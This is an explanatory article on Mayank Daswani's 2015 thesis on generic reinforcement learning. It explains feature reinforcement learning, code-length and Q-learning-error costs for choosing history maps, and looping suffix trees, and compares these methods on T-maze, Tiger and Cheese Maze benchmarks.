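# Mayank Daswani's "Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs": extending feature reinforcement learning to larger problems

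## From AIXI to feature reinforcement learning

Mayank Daswani completed his PhD thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, in 2015 at the Australian National University, under the supervision of Marcus Hutter. It is about reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The best-understood methods assume that the agent can see everything that matters about its present situation. Daswani dropped that assumption, so the agent has only a record of what it has seen and done, and must work out which parts of that record to act on. Hutter had proposed a framework for this in 2009, called feature reinforcement learning, which had worked on small test problems. Daswani wanted agents of this kind "that work in practice" in larger and more varied environments.

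### States, histories and values

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number, and then takes an action $a$. Everything up to time $t$ makes up the history:

$$h_t = o_1 r_1 a_1 \ldots o_{t-1} r_{t-1} a_{t-1} o_t r_t$$

The problem is easiest when it is a Markov decision process (MDP). There the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, so the agent can ignore older history. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an example, since the board holds all that a player needs. In an MDP each action $a$ in each state $s$ has a Q-value, the expected future reward of taking that action and acting well afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If $T$ stands for the transition probabilities and $R$ for the expected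 rewards, the Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T^a_{ss'}\,[R^a_{ss'} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$$

An agent that knows $T$ and $R$ can solve these equations by repeated substitution, a procedure called value iteration. An agent that does not know them can use Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates and after every step moves one entry a little way, by a learning rate $\eta$, towards what has just happened:

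$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl(r' + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\bigr)$$

Here $r'$ and $s'$ are the reward and the state that followed the action, and $b$ ranges over the actions the agent can take next.

Both methods need a state, and the latest observation often doesn't contain enough information to serve as one. In a standard test problem called Cheese Maze, a mouse moves through eleven cells and perceives only which sides of its current cell have walls. The eleven cells produce only six different observations. Several cells have walls to the left and right and openings above and below, but the way to the cheese is not the same from all of them. Q-learning on the observation alone blends the values of these different cells into one entry. Using the whole history as the state also fails, because no history ever occurs twice and so nothing learned in one state can be reused.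 The mouse needs something in between, such as the current walls, its last move, and the walls it saw before that move.

In general reinforcement learning, an agent must learn to act well when its observation may not be a Markov state and no one has hand-designed the right summary of its history.

### AIXI and its direct approximation

Hutter's earlier answer to the general problem was AIXI, an ideal agent that makes no choice of summary at all. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule for choosing an action in one line (in their notation each cycle starts with the action):

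$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a candidate environment that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces the history so far and then continues with one particular future. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The rest of the formula describes planning, which means adding up the rewards to a horizon of $m$ further steps, averaging over what the environment might do, and taking the best action at each point.

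If the true environment is computable, this mixture's prediction errors must converge to zero. The sum of their expected squares over the agent's whole life stays below $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for that environment. But nobody can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program will produce the required output or run forever. Even with a finite set of models, exhaustive planning takes time exponential in $m$. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that can guide the design of algorithms.

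Their algorithm, MC-AIXI-CTW, approximates both halves of AIXI. It replaces the set of all programs with the set of all prediction suffix trees up to a fixed depth $D$. A suffix tree is followed from its root by branching on the most recent symbols of the history, latest first, until a leaf is reached. In a prediction suffix tree, the leaf holds a probability for the next bit. In one of the paper's examples, the history 1110 leads to the leaf for "0, preceded by 1", where the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.3. Larger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI. Adding up the trees one by one would take time of order $2^{2^D}$, but context tree weighting, a technique from data compression, computes the exact mixture in time proportional to $D$.

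For planning, the agent uses a variant of UCT, a method that estimates the value of actions by simulating many continuations. Each simulation follows promising actions down a search tree to its edge, adds a node, and takes random actions until the horizon, with the mixture supplying observations and rewards. It then updates the averages along the path. Veness and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge when the environment depends on a bounded amount of recent history and the trees are deep enough. The agent stores no policy, as Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) point out in their review of the field, *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, so it has to run the planner again before each action, which takes a lot of computation.

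### Choosing one map by code length

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed another way to scale down AIXI, called ΦMDP. The agent looks for a single map φ that assigns a state to every history, treats these states as those of a small MDP, and solves that MDP with standard methods. It predicts only the states and rewards rather than the full observations, which could save a great deal of work when the observations are camera images.

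Everything then depends on how the agent compares maps, and it has only its history to compare them on. Hutter's score is

$$\text{Cost}(\varphi \mid h) = \text{CL}(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + \text{CL}(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + \text{CL}(\varphi)$$

where CL is code length, the number of bits needed to write a sequence down, and lower is better. The last term penalises complicated maps, and Hutter allows it to be dropped when all the candidates are simple. To compute the state code, one collects for each state and action the list of states that followed. A list of $n$ items drawn from $m$ possible values costs

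$$n H + \tfrac{m-1}{2} \log_2 n$$

bits. $H$ is the entropy of the observed frequencies, which is zero if the same thing always follows and high if anything may. The other term pays for recording the frequencies themselves: $n$ observations fix a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and writing a number to that precision takes half of $\log_2 n$ bits. The reward code works in the same way, with one list for each combination of state, action and next state.

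A map with too few states has a short state code, but it merges situations that give different rewards, so the rewards take more bits to encode. A map with too many states makes the rewards easy to predict, but its state code is longer because it has to encode many transition frequencies, each estimated from only a few cases. Hutter works out this trade-off for a toy source in which every observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the present one. The last two observations determine the reward, so they are the right summary. The table gives Hutter's formulas for maps that keep the last $k$ observations, and their values at 1,000 steps. The formulas assume that rewards depend on the state alone, and they leave out the code length of φ.

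| Observations kept | States | Cost in bits after $n$ steps | At $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2n + 1.5 \log_2 n$ | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | $2n + 4 \log_2 (n/2)$ | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | $n + 12 \log_2 (n/4)$ | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | $n + 40 \log_2 (n/8)$ | 1,279 |

Keeping two observations is clearly best. Keeping one is worse than keeping none, so a search that adds one observation at a time and accepts only improvements would never take the first step. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. At 20 steps, the one-state map scores slightly better than the correct one under the same formulas, at 46 bits against 48.

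Hutter already suspected that this cost probably penalises large state spaces too heavily, because it codes the states as well as the rewards, even though the rewards are what matter for the agent's task. The same paper therefore offers a second version, ICost, which averages over the possible state sequences and codes only the rewards. Hutter left open whether ICost was the right criterion.

### The search and the agent's loop

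Hutter's paper presented a design without experiments. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, built the first working agent, which later papers call CTΦMDP. Its maps are suffix trees over past actions and observations, and each leaf is a state. For example, if we ignore actions, the suffixes 0, 01, 011 and 111 form a tree whose state records how many 1s have come since the last 0, up to three.

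The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It takes 5,000 random actions and stores the history.
2. It searches for a suffix tree with a low cost on that history.
3. It turns the history into a sequence of states, estimates transition probabilities and rewards by counting, and finds Q-values by value iteration. The reward estimates include one imaginary best-possible reward for each state and action, so that actions with few trials look attractive.
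4. It acts for an epoch, improving the values by Q-learning, and adds the new experience to the history.
5. It returns to the search with the longer history.

The search is needed because there are far too many trees to try. It moves from one tree to a neighbour by splitting a leaf, so that the tree looks one symbol further back there, or by merging leaves again. Simulated annealing decides whether to keep the result. A better tree always replaces the current one, and a worse tree does so with probability

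$$e^{-(\text{Cost}(\varphi') - \text{Cost}(\varphi))/T}$$

where φ′ is the new tree and $T$, in this formula, is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Early on the search can therefore cross bad ground, like the one-observation map in the table above, and later it settles. In the simple version that Hutter had sketched, the temperature stays fixed and the probability halves with every bit of extra cost: a tree one bit worse gets through half the time, and a tree ten bits worse about once in a thousand.

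Nguyen and colleagues found ordinary annealing hard to use because nobody knows beforehand how fast to lower the temperature. They instead ran ten searches side by side at different fixed temperatures and let neighbouring searches swap trees, a method called parallel tempering. They also corrected the acceptance rule to account for the unequal numbers of possible splits and merges, and allowed only trees in which the current state, the next action and the next observation determine the next state. Splitting 01 into 001 and 101 in the example above breaks this condition, because an agent in state 0 that then observes a 1 cannot tell whether it has reached 001 or 101, so the search has to split 0 as well.

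They also changed the cost function, weighting the reward code nine times as heavily as the state code and cutting the penalty for recording frequencies to a tenth. With enough data these weights would not matter, but they added them because at realistic lengths the original penalty can prevent the right map from being chosen, much as it does at 20 steps in Hutter's example.

### What the framework had achieved by 2012

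*Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Hutter and Sunehag, 2010) gave the search some theoretical support by proving that choosing the map of lowest cost eventually picks a best one. An inferior map needs some fixed number of extra bits per step, while the penalty for model size grows more slowly than the history, so the extra bits eventually outweigh any saving from a smaller model.

For an agent that acts, the theorem assumes that the class of maps is finite and that each map is a finite-state machine whose state depends on a bounded stretch of recent history. It also assumes that a machine of the same kind generates the environment, that long-run frequencies in the environment converge, and that the frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state converge. Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a time after which the map of lowest ICost always leads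 to the optimal model of the rewards. The proof gives no bound on that time. Hutter and Sunehag also left open how the agent should choose its actions, so their result is about prediction. They proved it for ICost rather than for the reweighted cost that CTΦMDP minimises.

The experiments used four small problems on which Veness and colleagues had tested MC-AIXI-CTW. Nguyen and colleagues kept one set of parameters throughout and averaged the reward over 5,000 actions and then over ten runs.

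| Problem | Task | States in the tree found | Compared with MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Grid | Reach one corner when observations carry no information | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps |
| Tiger | Listen, with 85% accuracy, before opening one of two doors | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps |
| Cheese Maze | Find the cheese by the walls of the present cell | 43 | Slightly worse at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 |
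| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against a fixed, game-theoretically optimal opponent | 89 | Comparable |

CTΦMDP did better overall than two other history-based agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, which grows a suffix tree by local statistical tests, caught up on Grid and Tiger but stayed behind on the other two. Active-LZ, which builds on a file-compression scheme, had still not solved the grid after 50,000 steps. More strikingly, CTΦMDP finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW needed hours. A single well-chosen map with a quick table update at each step performed as well here as a mixture over all trees combined with a planner.

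Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that all four problems suit suffix trees and need only short-term memory. The agent also went through its loop only once in these runs, so the map came entirely from the 5,000 random actions. That is enough in a maze of eleven cells, but in a large environment an agent acting at random may never reach the places that a good map has to distinguish.

Phuong Nguyen's PhD thesis, *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, examined the original cost functions theoretically and experimentally on a range of toy examples and reported faults in them. Hutter had worried that the cost function favours maps that are too small. Daswani and colleagues describe the opposite error. The cost function also favours maps that predict things irrelevant to value, so the map can grow much larger than it needs to be. Suppose that one situation always gives a reward of 1 and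 another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, and that they are otherwise alike. They have the same value to the agent, but distinguishing them shortens the reward code. Reweighting the terms of the cost function would not obviously correct both errors.

### Where suffix trees fail

Daswani names two weaknesses of the suffix trees on which the best agents in the framework then relied: long-term dependencies and large observation spaces.

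Suffix trees handle long memory poorly because, to use an observation from twenty steps back, they must first branch on everything that came later, relevant or not. If each step can bring either of two observations, in any order, this takes $2^{20}$ leaves, about a million, and the agent has to learn values for each separately. An ordinary suffix tree cannot skip irrelevant observations the way a person can remember a sign at the start of a corridor and ignore the corridor. Daswani's looping suffix trees can, because some of their leaves lead back to an earlier node.

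Large observation spaces make the trees wide. Splitting a leaf on an observation creates a branch for every possible observation, so two camera images that differ in one pixel go down separate branches as if they had nothing in common. The number of possible trees also makes the search harder. Cheese Maze has four actions and six observations. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, it has 65 possible trees that cover one observation and one action, and more than $10^{43}$ that cover two of each. The restriction to trees with a settled next state removes many of these, but the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with depth.

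Nguyen's thesis then presented an agent, CTMRL, that computes the best tree directly and so needs no random search. On larger problems, CTMRL had to break each observation into bits, and its trees used so much memory that it discarded them at the start of every loop and rebuilt them from only the latest stretch of history. Daswani and colleagues judged that this wasted too much data and that large observation spaces called for function approximation, in which the agent computes values from features of the history instead of keeping a separate table entry for every state.

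## Remembering distant events with looping suffix trees

The T-maze is a standard test of long memory in reinforcement learning. The agent starts at the foot of a T, where it sees a cue, either 1 or 2. It then walks down a corridor, observing 0 in every cell until it reaches the junction, where it observes 3. There it must turn left if the cue was 1 and right if it was 2. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, and every other step gives −0.1. In a maze of length 50, a perfect agent averages −0.018 per step, since 49 steps at −0.1 and one at 4 add up to −0.9. An agent that never receives the reward of 4 averages −0.1.

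An ordinary suffix tree would have to be as deep as the corridor is long, and the search for a map builds it one split at a time. Splitting the leaf for 3 lets the agent look one step further back, but it finds only a corridor cell there, which doesn't help it decide which way to turn. Only the last split helps, so simulated annealing would have to accept dozens of useless splits in a row to reach it. CTΦMDP, the suffix-tree agent from 2011, failed on corridors longer than 5.

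### How a looping tree reads the history

Holmes and Isbell (2006), in *Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State*, had already found a more compact kind of tree. They studied deterministic environments with a hidden state, where the hidden state and the action determine both the next hidden state and the observation. They proved that a finite suffix tree with loops can always capture the hidden state of such an environment completely, and they gave an algorithm that learns the tree from a sufficient sample of experience.

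Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, brought these trees into the ΦMDP framework and extended them to stochastic environments. (The full paper is in Deisenroth, Szepesvári and Peters (eds., 2012), *Proceedings of the 10th European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning*.) They define a looping suffix tree as a suffix tree in which any leaf may loop back to one of its ancestors. The leaves without loops are the states.

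To find the current state, the agent reads the history backwards down the tree, as it would with an ordinary suffix tree. At a leaf with a loop it jumps to the ancestor without using up an observation and reads on from there. It stops when it reaches a leaf without a loop.

The paper's example has two observations, 0 and 1, and three states. If the latest observation is 0, the state is $s_0$. If it is 1, the agent reads the observation before it, and a second 1 gives $s_2$. If it finds a 0 there, it reads one further back: another 0 gives $s_1$, while a 1 leads to a loop, which returns to the node that the agent reached after reading the first 1. The history 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 then produces these states:

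| Step | Observations read, latest first | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $s_0$ |
| 2 | 0 | $s_0$ |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | $s_1$ |
| 4 | 1, 1 | $s_2$ |
| 5 | 0 | $s_0$ |
| 6 | 1, 0, 1, then the loop, then 1 | $s_2$ |

At step 6 the loop skips a 0 and a 1. It would skip any number of such pairs, whereas an ordinary tree would need two more levels for each pair.

In the T-maze, a tree with two levels is enough for a corridor of any length. Below the branch for the junction, the leaf for 0 loops back to its parent, so the agent reads backwards past all the corridor cells until it reaches a 1 or a 2.

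### The search over looping trees

Holmes and Isbell's test for where to put a loop doesn't carry over to environments with chance, because there a loop can change the probabilities of the transitions as well as which transitions are possible. Daswani and colleagues let the ΦMDP cost decide instead. Their agent, LSTΦMDP, puts a weight α on the state code and 1 − α on the reward code, so that α = 0.1 gives the nine-to-one weighting that CTΦMDP used. The code length of a looping tree is

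$$\text{CL}(\varphi) = \text{nodes} + 2 \log_2(\text{nodes}) \times \text{loops}$$

Encoding a looping tree takes one bit per node for its shape, plus the addresses of each loop's start and end nodes. The two-level tree for the T-maze, with nine nodes and one loop, therefore takes about 15 bits. An ordinary tree that reaches back 50 steps along a single branch has about 200 nodes and takes about 200 bits.

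Simulated annealing starts from the tree with one level. At each step it picks a random state and tries one of four moves. Two are those of the search over ordinary suffix trees: splitting the state, or merging it with its siblings if they are all states too. The other two are new:

- *Add loop* turns the state into a leaf that loops to its parent, or makes an existing loop reach one level higher.
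- *Remove loop* shortens a loop by one level, or turns a leaf whose loop is already at its shortest back into a state.

The moves are small because larger jumps failed in early trials. One move can still change the cost a lot, since a single loop may account for a long stretch of history. The search can add a loop only when the tree has more than twice as many states as there are observations. In the T-maze, it must therefore make at least two splits before adding the first loop, so the agent often settles on a tree that contains the two-level tree plus some unnecessary branches. These branches add a few bits to the cost but don't change how the agent acts.

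Loops also create a problem that ordinary trees rarely have. If the agent follows a loop back to the beginning of the history without reaching a state, the tree assigns no proper state to the current moment, and Daswani and colleagues call the tree inconsistent with the history. They discard such trees and mark the nodes responsible so that the search doesn't try the same loops again. This is safe only if the right tree is consistent. They ensured this in the T-maze by starting the history at the beginning of an episode, so that there is always a cue to find.

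### Results in the T-maze

In every experiment, the agent first took some random actions, then worked in epochs of 100 steps and searched again for a map after each one. For most of the run, one action in ten was random. On the T-maze of length 50, all 50 runs reached the optimal policy once the random actions stopped at epoch 400.

To compare LSTΦMDP with other methods, Daswani and colleagues raised the corridor length from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, with ten runs of 500 epochs at each length. They counted a run as successful if the agent earned the optimal reward in at least the last ten epochs. They then tested LSTΦMDP on longer corridors until it did worse than the best neural method had done at length 100.

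| Method | Result by corridor length |
|---|---|
| CTΦMDP | No success beyond 5 |
| Echo state networks | No success beyond 25 |
| RL-LSTM | More and more failed runs beyond 50 |
| Recurrent policy gradients | All runs succeed up to 90, three fail at 100 |
| LSTΦMDP | At most one failed run per length up to 100, six successes in ten at 160 |

The three methods in the middle of the table use recurrent neural networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. RL-LSTM and recurrent policy gradients use long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design with gates that control what the memory keeps. Recurrent policy gradients needed about 2 million steps at length 100, while LSTΦMDP used 50,000 at every length.

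Daswani describes the thesis's T-maze results as the best to date. That is a fair reading of the table, but he and his co-authors took the neural network figures from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves. The task also suits looping trees unusually well. The tree LSTΦMDP has to find is the same at length 10 and at length 160, so the map is no harder to represent when the corridor is longer, although the reward is harder to reach. A recurrent network has to learn to retain the cue through the whole corridor.

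Two harder versions, both of length 50, added randomness. In the first, each corridor cell gave one of two observations at random. A looping tree only needs to skip both observations, whereas an ordinary tree would need a separate branch for every possible sequence of corridor observations. Most runs reached the optimum of −0.018, and the others failed mainly because the agent found the reward too rarely. In the second version, the cue was also right only 80% of the time, which lowered the best possible average to about −0.034. The agent finished at −0.042.

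### Tiger and the locked door

A larger class of maps might have made the search worse on problems that need no loops. Daswani and colleagues tested this by running LSTΦMDP on Tiger, the two-door listening problem that CTΦMDP had already solved. The two agents performed almost identically, but only after the researchers lowered α to 0.01. A loop merges many situations into one, which shortens the state code so much that the search can accept a tree that predicts rewards badly. A low α gives the state code less weight, so the search is less likely to accept such a tree.

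In the locked door problem, which was new, the agent moves around a 7×7 room with a door in one corner and a key in another, and normally perceives only the walls next to it. It gets a reward of 10 for visiting the door with the key, −5 for bumping into a wall and −1 for any other step. The door looks the same whether or not the agent has the key, so the agent must remember having picked it up, however long ago that was. In runs of 100,000 steps, LSTΦMDP found a near-optimal policy about half the time. CTΦMDP learned to avoid the walls and then stopped improving. The published learning curve for LSTΦMDP covers only the near-optimal runs, so it doesn't show how the other half behaved. The paper also gives α as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another.

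### Why some runs fail and why the search is slow

Daswani and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee for looping trees. The earlier consistency theorem for feature reinforcement learning covers maps whose state depends on a bounded stretch of recent history, but a loop can make the state depend on events arbitrarily far back.

The unsuccessful runs they examined on the basic T-maze failed because the agent had seen the reward at most twice. With so few rewards in the history, a map that predicts them badly is barely penalized. The agent then acts on this bad map, which keeps it away from the reward, so the evidence against the map hardly grows. An agent that missed the reward early had little chance of finding it later. Like CTΦMDP, LSTΦMDP uses an imaginary high reward to encourage exploration, but in long corridors this and the random actions were not enough.

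The search also takes a lot of computation. For each new tree it considers, the agent has to recompute the whole state sequence before it can compute the cost. With an ordinary tree of depth $d$ and a history of $n$ steps, this takes time of order $dn$ at worst, because each lookup goes back at most $d$ steps. A loop may send every lookup back to the start of the history, so the worst case is of order $n^2$. At the end of a T-maze run, $n$ is 50,000, so for a tree of depth 50, $dn$ is 2.5 million and $n^2$ is 2.5 billion.

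Actual running times were less extreme. On Tiger, an average run took 11.5 seconds with LSTΦMDP and 11.3 with CTΦMDP. On the T-maze of length 50, LSTΦMDP took 217 seconds and CTΦMDP took 38. Daswani and colleagues explain that CTΦMDP was faster there because it stayed on the smallest tree, with four states, and so spent less time annealing. Since LSTΦMDP's search succeeded and CTΦMDP's got stuck, the difference is little evidence of how much time the loops themselves add.

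The authors hoped to restrict the search to looping trees in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. The agent could then update its state step by step, and computing the sequence would take time of order $n$. That would make each candidate faster to evaluate but would not reduce the number of candidates. At the end of the thesis, Daswani still lists the need for a random search as one of two major problems with the framework.

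### Maps built from logical predicates

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, enlarged the class of maps in another way and did not use annealing. They used predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the history written in a formal logic, such as whether the infection rate in some group is above a given level. Any set of predicates defines a map, with the answers together forming the state. A predicate can refer to something arbitrarily far back, so "the last cue was 1" would be enough to solve the T-maze at any length, provided someone had included it among the candidates.

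Yang-Zhao and colleagues dropped the state code from the cost altogether, which amounts to setting α to 0. They argued that the state code is computed without regard to reward and so carries no information of its own about what the agent should do. Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, then works in three stages:

1. It selects predicates. For each possible reward, it asks in which states and after which actions the odds of that reward exceed a threshold. It writes the answer as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes-or-no tests, and removes every predicate that makes no difference to the outcome. The result depends on the order of the tests, so the agent repeats this on many small random sets of predicates and keeps those that survive most often.
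2. It predicts states and rewards with context tree weighting, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but the trees branch on the selected predicates instead of on raw observations.
3. It plans with the same kind of simulation as MC-AIXI-CTW. Since there are now few states, it can keep its value estimates from one step to the next and needs fewer simulations.

The agent matched or beat U-Tree and a second method that grows decision trees on four small problems, with all three choosing from the same predicates. The main test was to control an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links. At each step, each person tests positive, tests negative or goes untested, which gives $3^{1133}$ possible observations, far too many for a tree that branches on whole observations. The agent could do nothing, vaccinate or quarantine, and had 1,489 candidate predicates.

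When vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. When they were strong, it mostly vaccinated. The two tree-growing methods did not improve, and neither did Φ-AIXI-CTW when a standard random forest chose its predicates, so the selection step mattered. With strong vaccines, however, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. None of the candidate predicates contained enough information to reveal this. The method can handle much larger observations than a suffix tree, but what it can remember depends on the predicates that people supply.

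### Neural networks on the same kind of test

Neural agents now routinely solve short T-mazes, though some designs still fail. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, trained several agents by trial and error on corridors of up to 10 steps. An LSTM agent succeeded every time. GTrXL, a transformer-based agent, succeeded in 43% to 57% of episodes, about as often as guessing would. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL's training is unstable when rewards are rare, because it did well on another simple memory task with frequent rewards.

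They also joined several corridors together, each with a new cue that replaces the old one. In a follow-up, *ALER*, the same group (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer corridors than those used in training. After training on ten corridors of 10 steps, the LSTM agent's success rate fell below 50% with 20-step corridors and to zero with 30-step ones. ALER, which adds a separate memory with slots to an LSTM, still succeeded every time at 30 steps. A looping tree that had learned to skip corridor cells would be unaffected by how many there were, and because it reads the history backwards, it would always reach the newest cue first.

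Much longer corridors are a problem for recurrent networks in particular. *Memo* (2025), which uses a T-maze of 2,000 steps, argues that this is because a network can learn to keep the cue only if the training signal travels back through the whole corridor. In *ELMUR*, Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025) trained a transformer with an external memory in each layer on short corridors, and it succeeded in every test on corridors of up to a million steps. However, it learned by imitating demonstrations, so it never had to find the reward for itself, which LSTΦMDP had been unable to do in its failed T-maze runs.

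## Choosing states by how well they predict value

Looping suffix trees gave the agent more maps to choose from but did not change how it scored them. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) replaced the score with one that rates a map by how well its states predict the reward the agent can expect. The agent no longer needs to predict its next state.

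### What the code-length cost rewards

The original ΦMDP cost is the number of bits needed to encode the states plus the number needed to encode the rewards. Hutter had the agent encode states instead of observations so that it could ignore details that don't matter. Suffix trees lose this advantage. Any tree with at least one split sorts histories by their latest observation, so the sequence of states reveals the whole sequence of observations. A map can therefore lower its cost by predicting any detail of what the agent sees, relevant or not.

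Suppose that each observation includes a lamp that repeatedly goes on, on, off, off and has nothing to do with reward. An agent that remembers one observation can't tell whether the lamp is about to change, which adds one bit per step to the state code. Remembering two observations lets the agent always predict the lamp, so over 10,000 steps it shortens the state code by 10,000 bits. In a small problem, that is far more than the penalty for the extra states. Even if the state code is weighted at a tenth, as in CTΦMDP, the saving is 1,000 bits. The agent ends up with states that track the lamp, and must learn the value of every action separately in each of them.

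### A cost made of Q-learning errors

The new cost starts from the error that Q-learning corrects at each step. With the states that φ assigns, this error is

$$\Delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(\varphi(h_{t+1}),a) - Q(\varphi(h_t),a_t)$$

It is the reward the agent received, plus the discounted value it then expected, minus the value it had expected before. The cost of a map is

$$\text{Cost}_{QL}(\varphi) = \min_{Q}\; \tfrac12 \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta_t^2 \;+\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,|S|\,|A|\,\log_2 n$$

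where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the length of the history and β is a constant that the researcher sets. The first term measures how badly the best Q-table for this map predicts value. The second charges for every entry in that table, and it grows with $\log_2 n$ for the same reason as Hutter's penalty.

On Tiger, the problem with two doors, the agent's best suffix tree has seven states and there are three actions, so the table has 21 entries. With β = 1 and 10,000 steps, the penalty for these entries is about 140. For a linear function with 15 features, of the kind described below, it is about 100. Both penalties are small compared with the errors, since a single unexpected meeting with the tiger, which gives a reward of −100, adds about 5,000 to the first term. The penalty therefore matters mainly when choosing between maps that predict about equally well.

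The expected squared error for an action $a$ in a state $s$ has two parts:

$$E[\Delta^2 \mid s,a] = \bigl(E[\Delta \mid s,a]\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}\bigl(r' + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) \mid s,a\bigr)$$

The squared average is the Bellman error. It is zero when the Q-values satisfy the equations for an MDP, and Q-learning with a table can bring it to zero. The variance measures how much the outcome varies for a given state and action. If one state combines two look-alike cells of Cheese Maze, and stepping down reaches the cheese from only one of them, the same action sometimes earns 10 and sometimes −1. A map that assigns the cells to different states removes this variance.

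However, separating situations of equal value, such as a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, does not improve a map. The errors stay the same, and the larger table increases the penalty. The chosen map leaves out the lamp for the same reason.

Minimising over Q as written would sometimes select the wrong values. Suppose that a state leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and ignore discounting. The correct values for the three states are 0.5, 1 and 0, which leave an average squared error of 0.25 per pass. Changing the last two to 0.75 and 0.25 spreads the error over two steps and halves the total to 0.125. The agent avoids this problem because it runs Q-learning over the history and then adds up the squared errors that the resulting values leave, rather than carrying out the minimisation.

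β also has to be chosen carefully. Daswani and colleagues interpret the squared errors as a code length for rewards that follow a bell curve of fixed width, so if every reward were ten times as large, the squared-error term would grow a hundredfold while the penalty stayed the same. In their experiments, β ranged from 0.02 on Cheese Maze to 2 on the largest problem.

### From tables to features

The hQL (history Q-learning) agent combines this cost with suffix trees. It begins with 200 random actions. At the start of each epoch, it tries a few neighbouring maps by simulated annealing (10 in the experiments with trees), then acts on the chosen map. It must run new passes of Q-learning through the stored history for each candidate map. Many policies produced that history, but Q-learning can learn the value of the best policy from actions that other policies chose.

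Since the cost needs no table of transitions between states, it also works when there are no separate states. In FAhQL, the version with function approximation, the agent computes

$$Q(h,a) = w_1\,\xi_1(h,a) + \cdots + w_k\,\xi_k(h,a)$$

from $k$ features ξ of the history, each with a learned weight $w$. The penalty becomes $\tfrac{\beta}{2} k \log_2 n$. Daswani and colleagues used two kinds of feature:

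- An *event selector* tests whether the observation $m$ steps back was a particular one, such as "the observation before last was a growl on the left".
- A *bit selector* tests whether one particular bit of the observation $m$ steps back was 0 or 1.

The search adds or removes one feature at a time. Other methods of the period started with all possible features and pushed most of their weights to zero, but a growing history has too many possible features for that.

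The Tiger problem shows how the features save space. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After a single sound, opening the door on the opposite side gives an average reward of −6.5. After two matching sounds at the start of an episode, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and the average reward for opening that door rises to about 6.7. The suffix tree needs a separate state for each pair of sounds, while the linear function can weight each of the last two sounds separately, so that a door is worth opening only when both sounds match. With five events and three actions, the linear function has 15 weights.

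Neither agent is guaranteed to behave well. Daswani and colleagues sketch an argument, similar to the earlier consistency theorem, that the agent eventually chooses a map with the smallest possible Q-learning error if the class of maps is finite and the frequency of every combination of state, action, next state and reward settles down. But their agent keeps changing its policy, which changes these frequencies, so they cannot ensure that the frequencies settle. With linear features, Q-learning may also diverge, with its weights growing without limit. They considered a variant called Greedy-GQ, but its guarantees hold only when the agent's behaviour is fixed. They used ordinary Q-learning instead, and it did not diverge in their experiments.

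### Results on Tiger and Cheese Maze

Daswani and colleagues ran hQL, FAhQL and the original ΦMDP agent 30 times on each problem, for 100 epochs of 100 steps.

| Problem | Speed of learning | Entries or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | All three very similar | 21 for hQL and ΦMDP, usually 15 to 18 for FAhQL |
| Cheese Maze | hQL fastest, ΦMDP converged only in the last few epochs | 64 at best for hQL, usually 36 for FAhQL |

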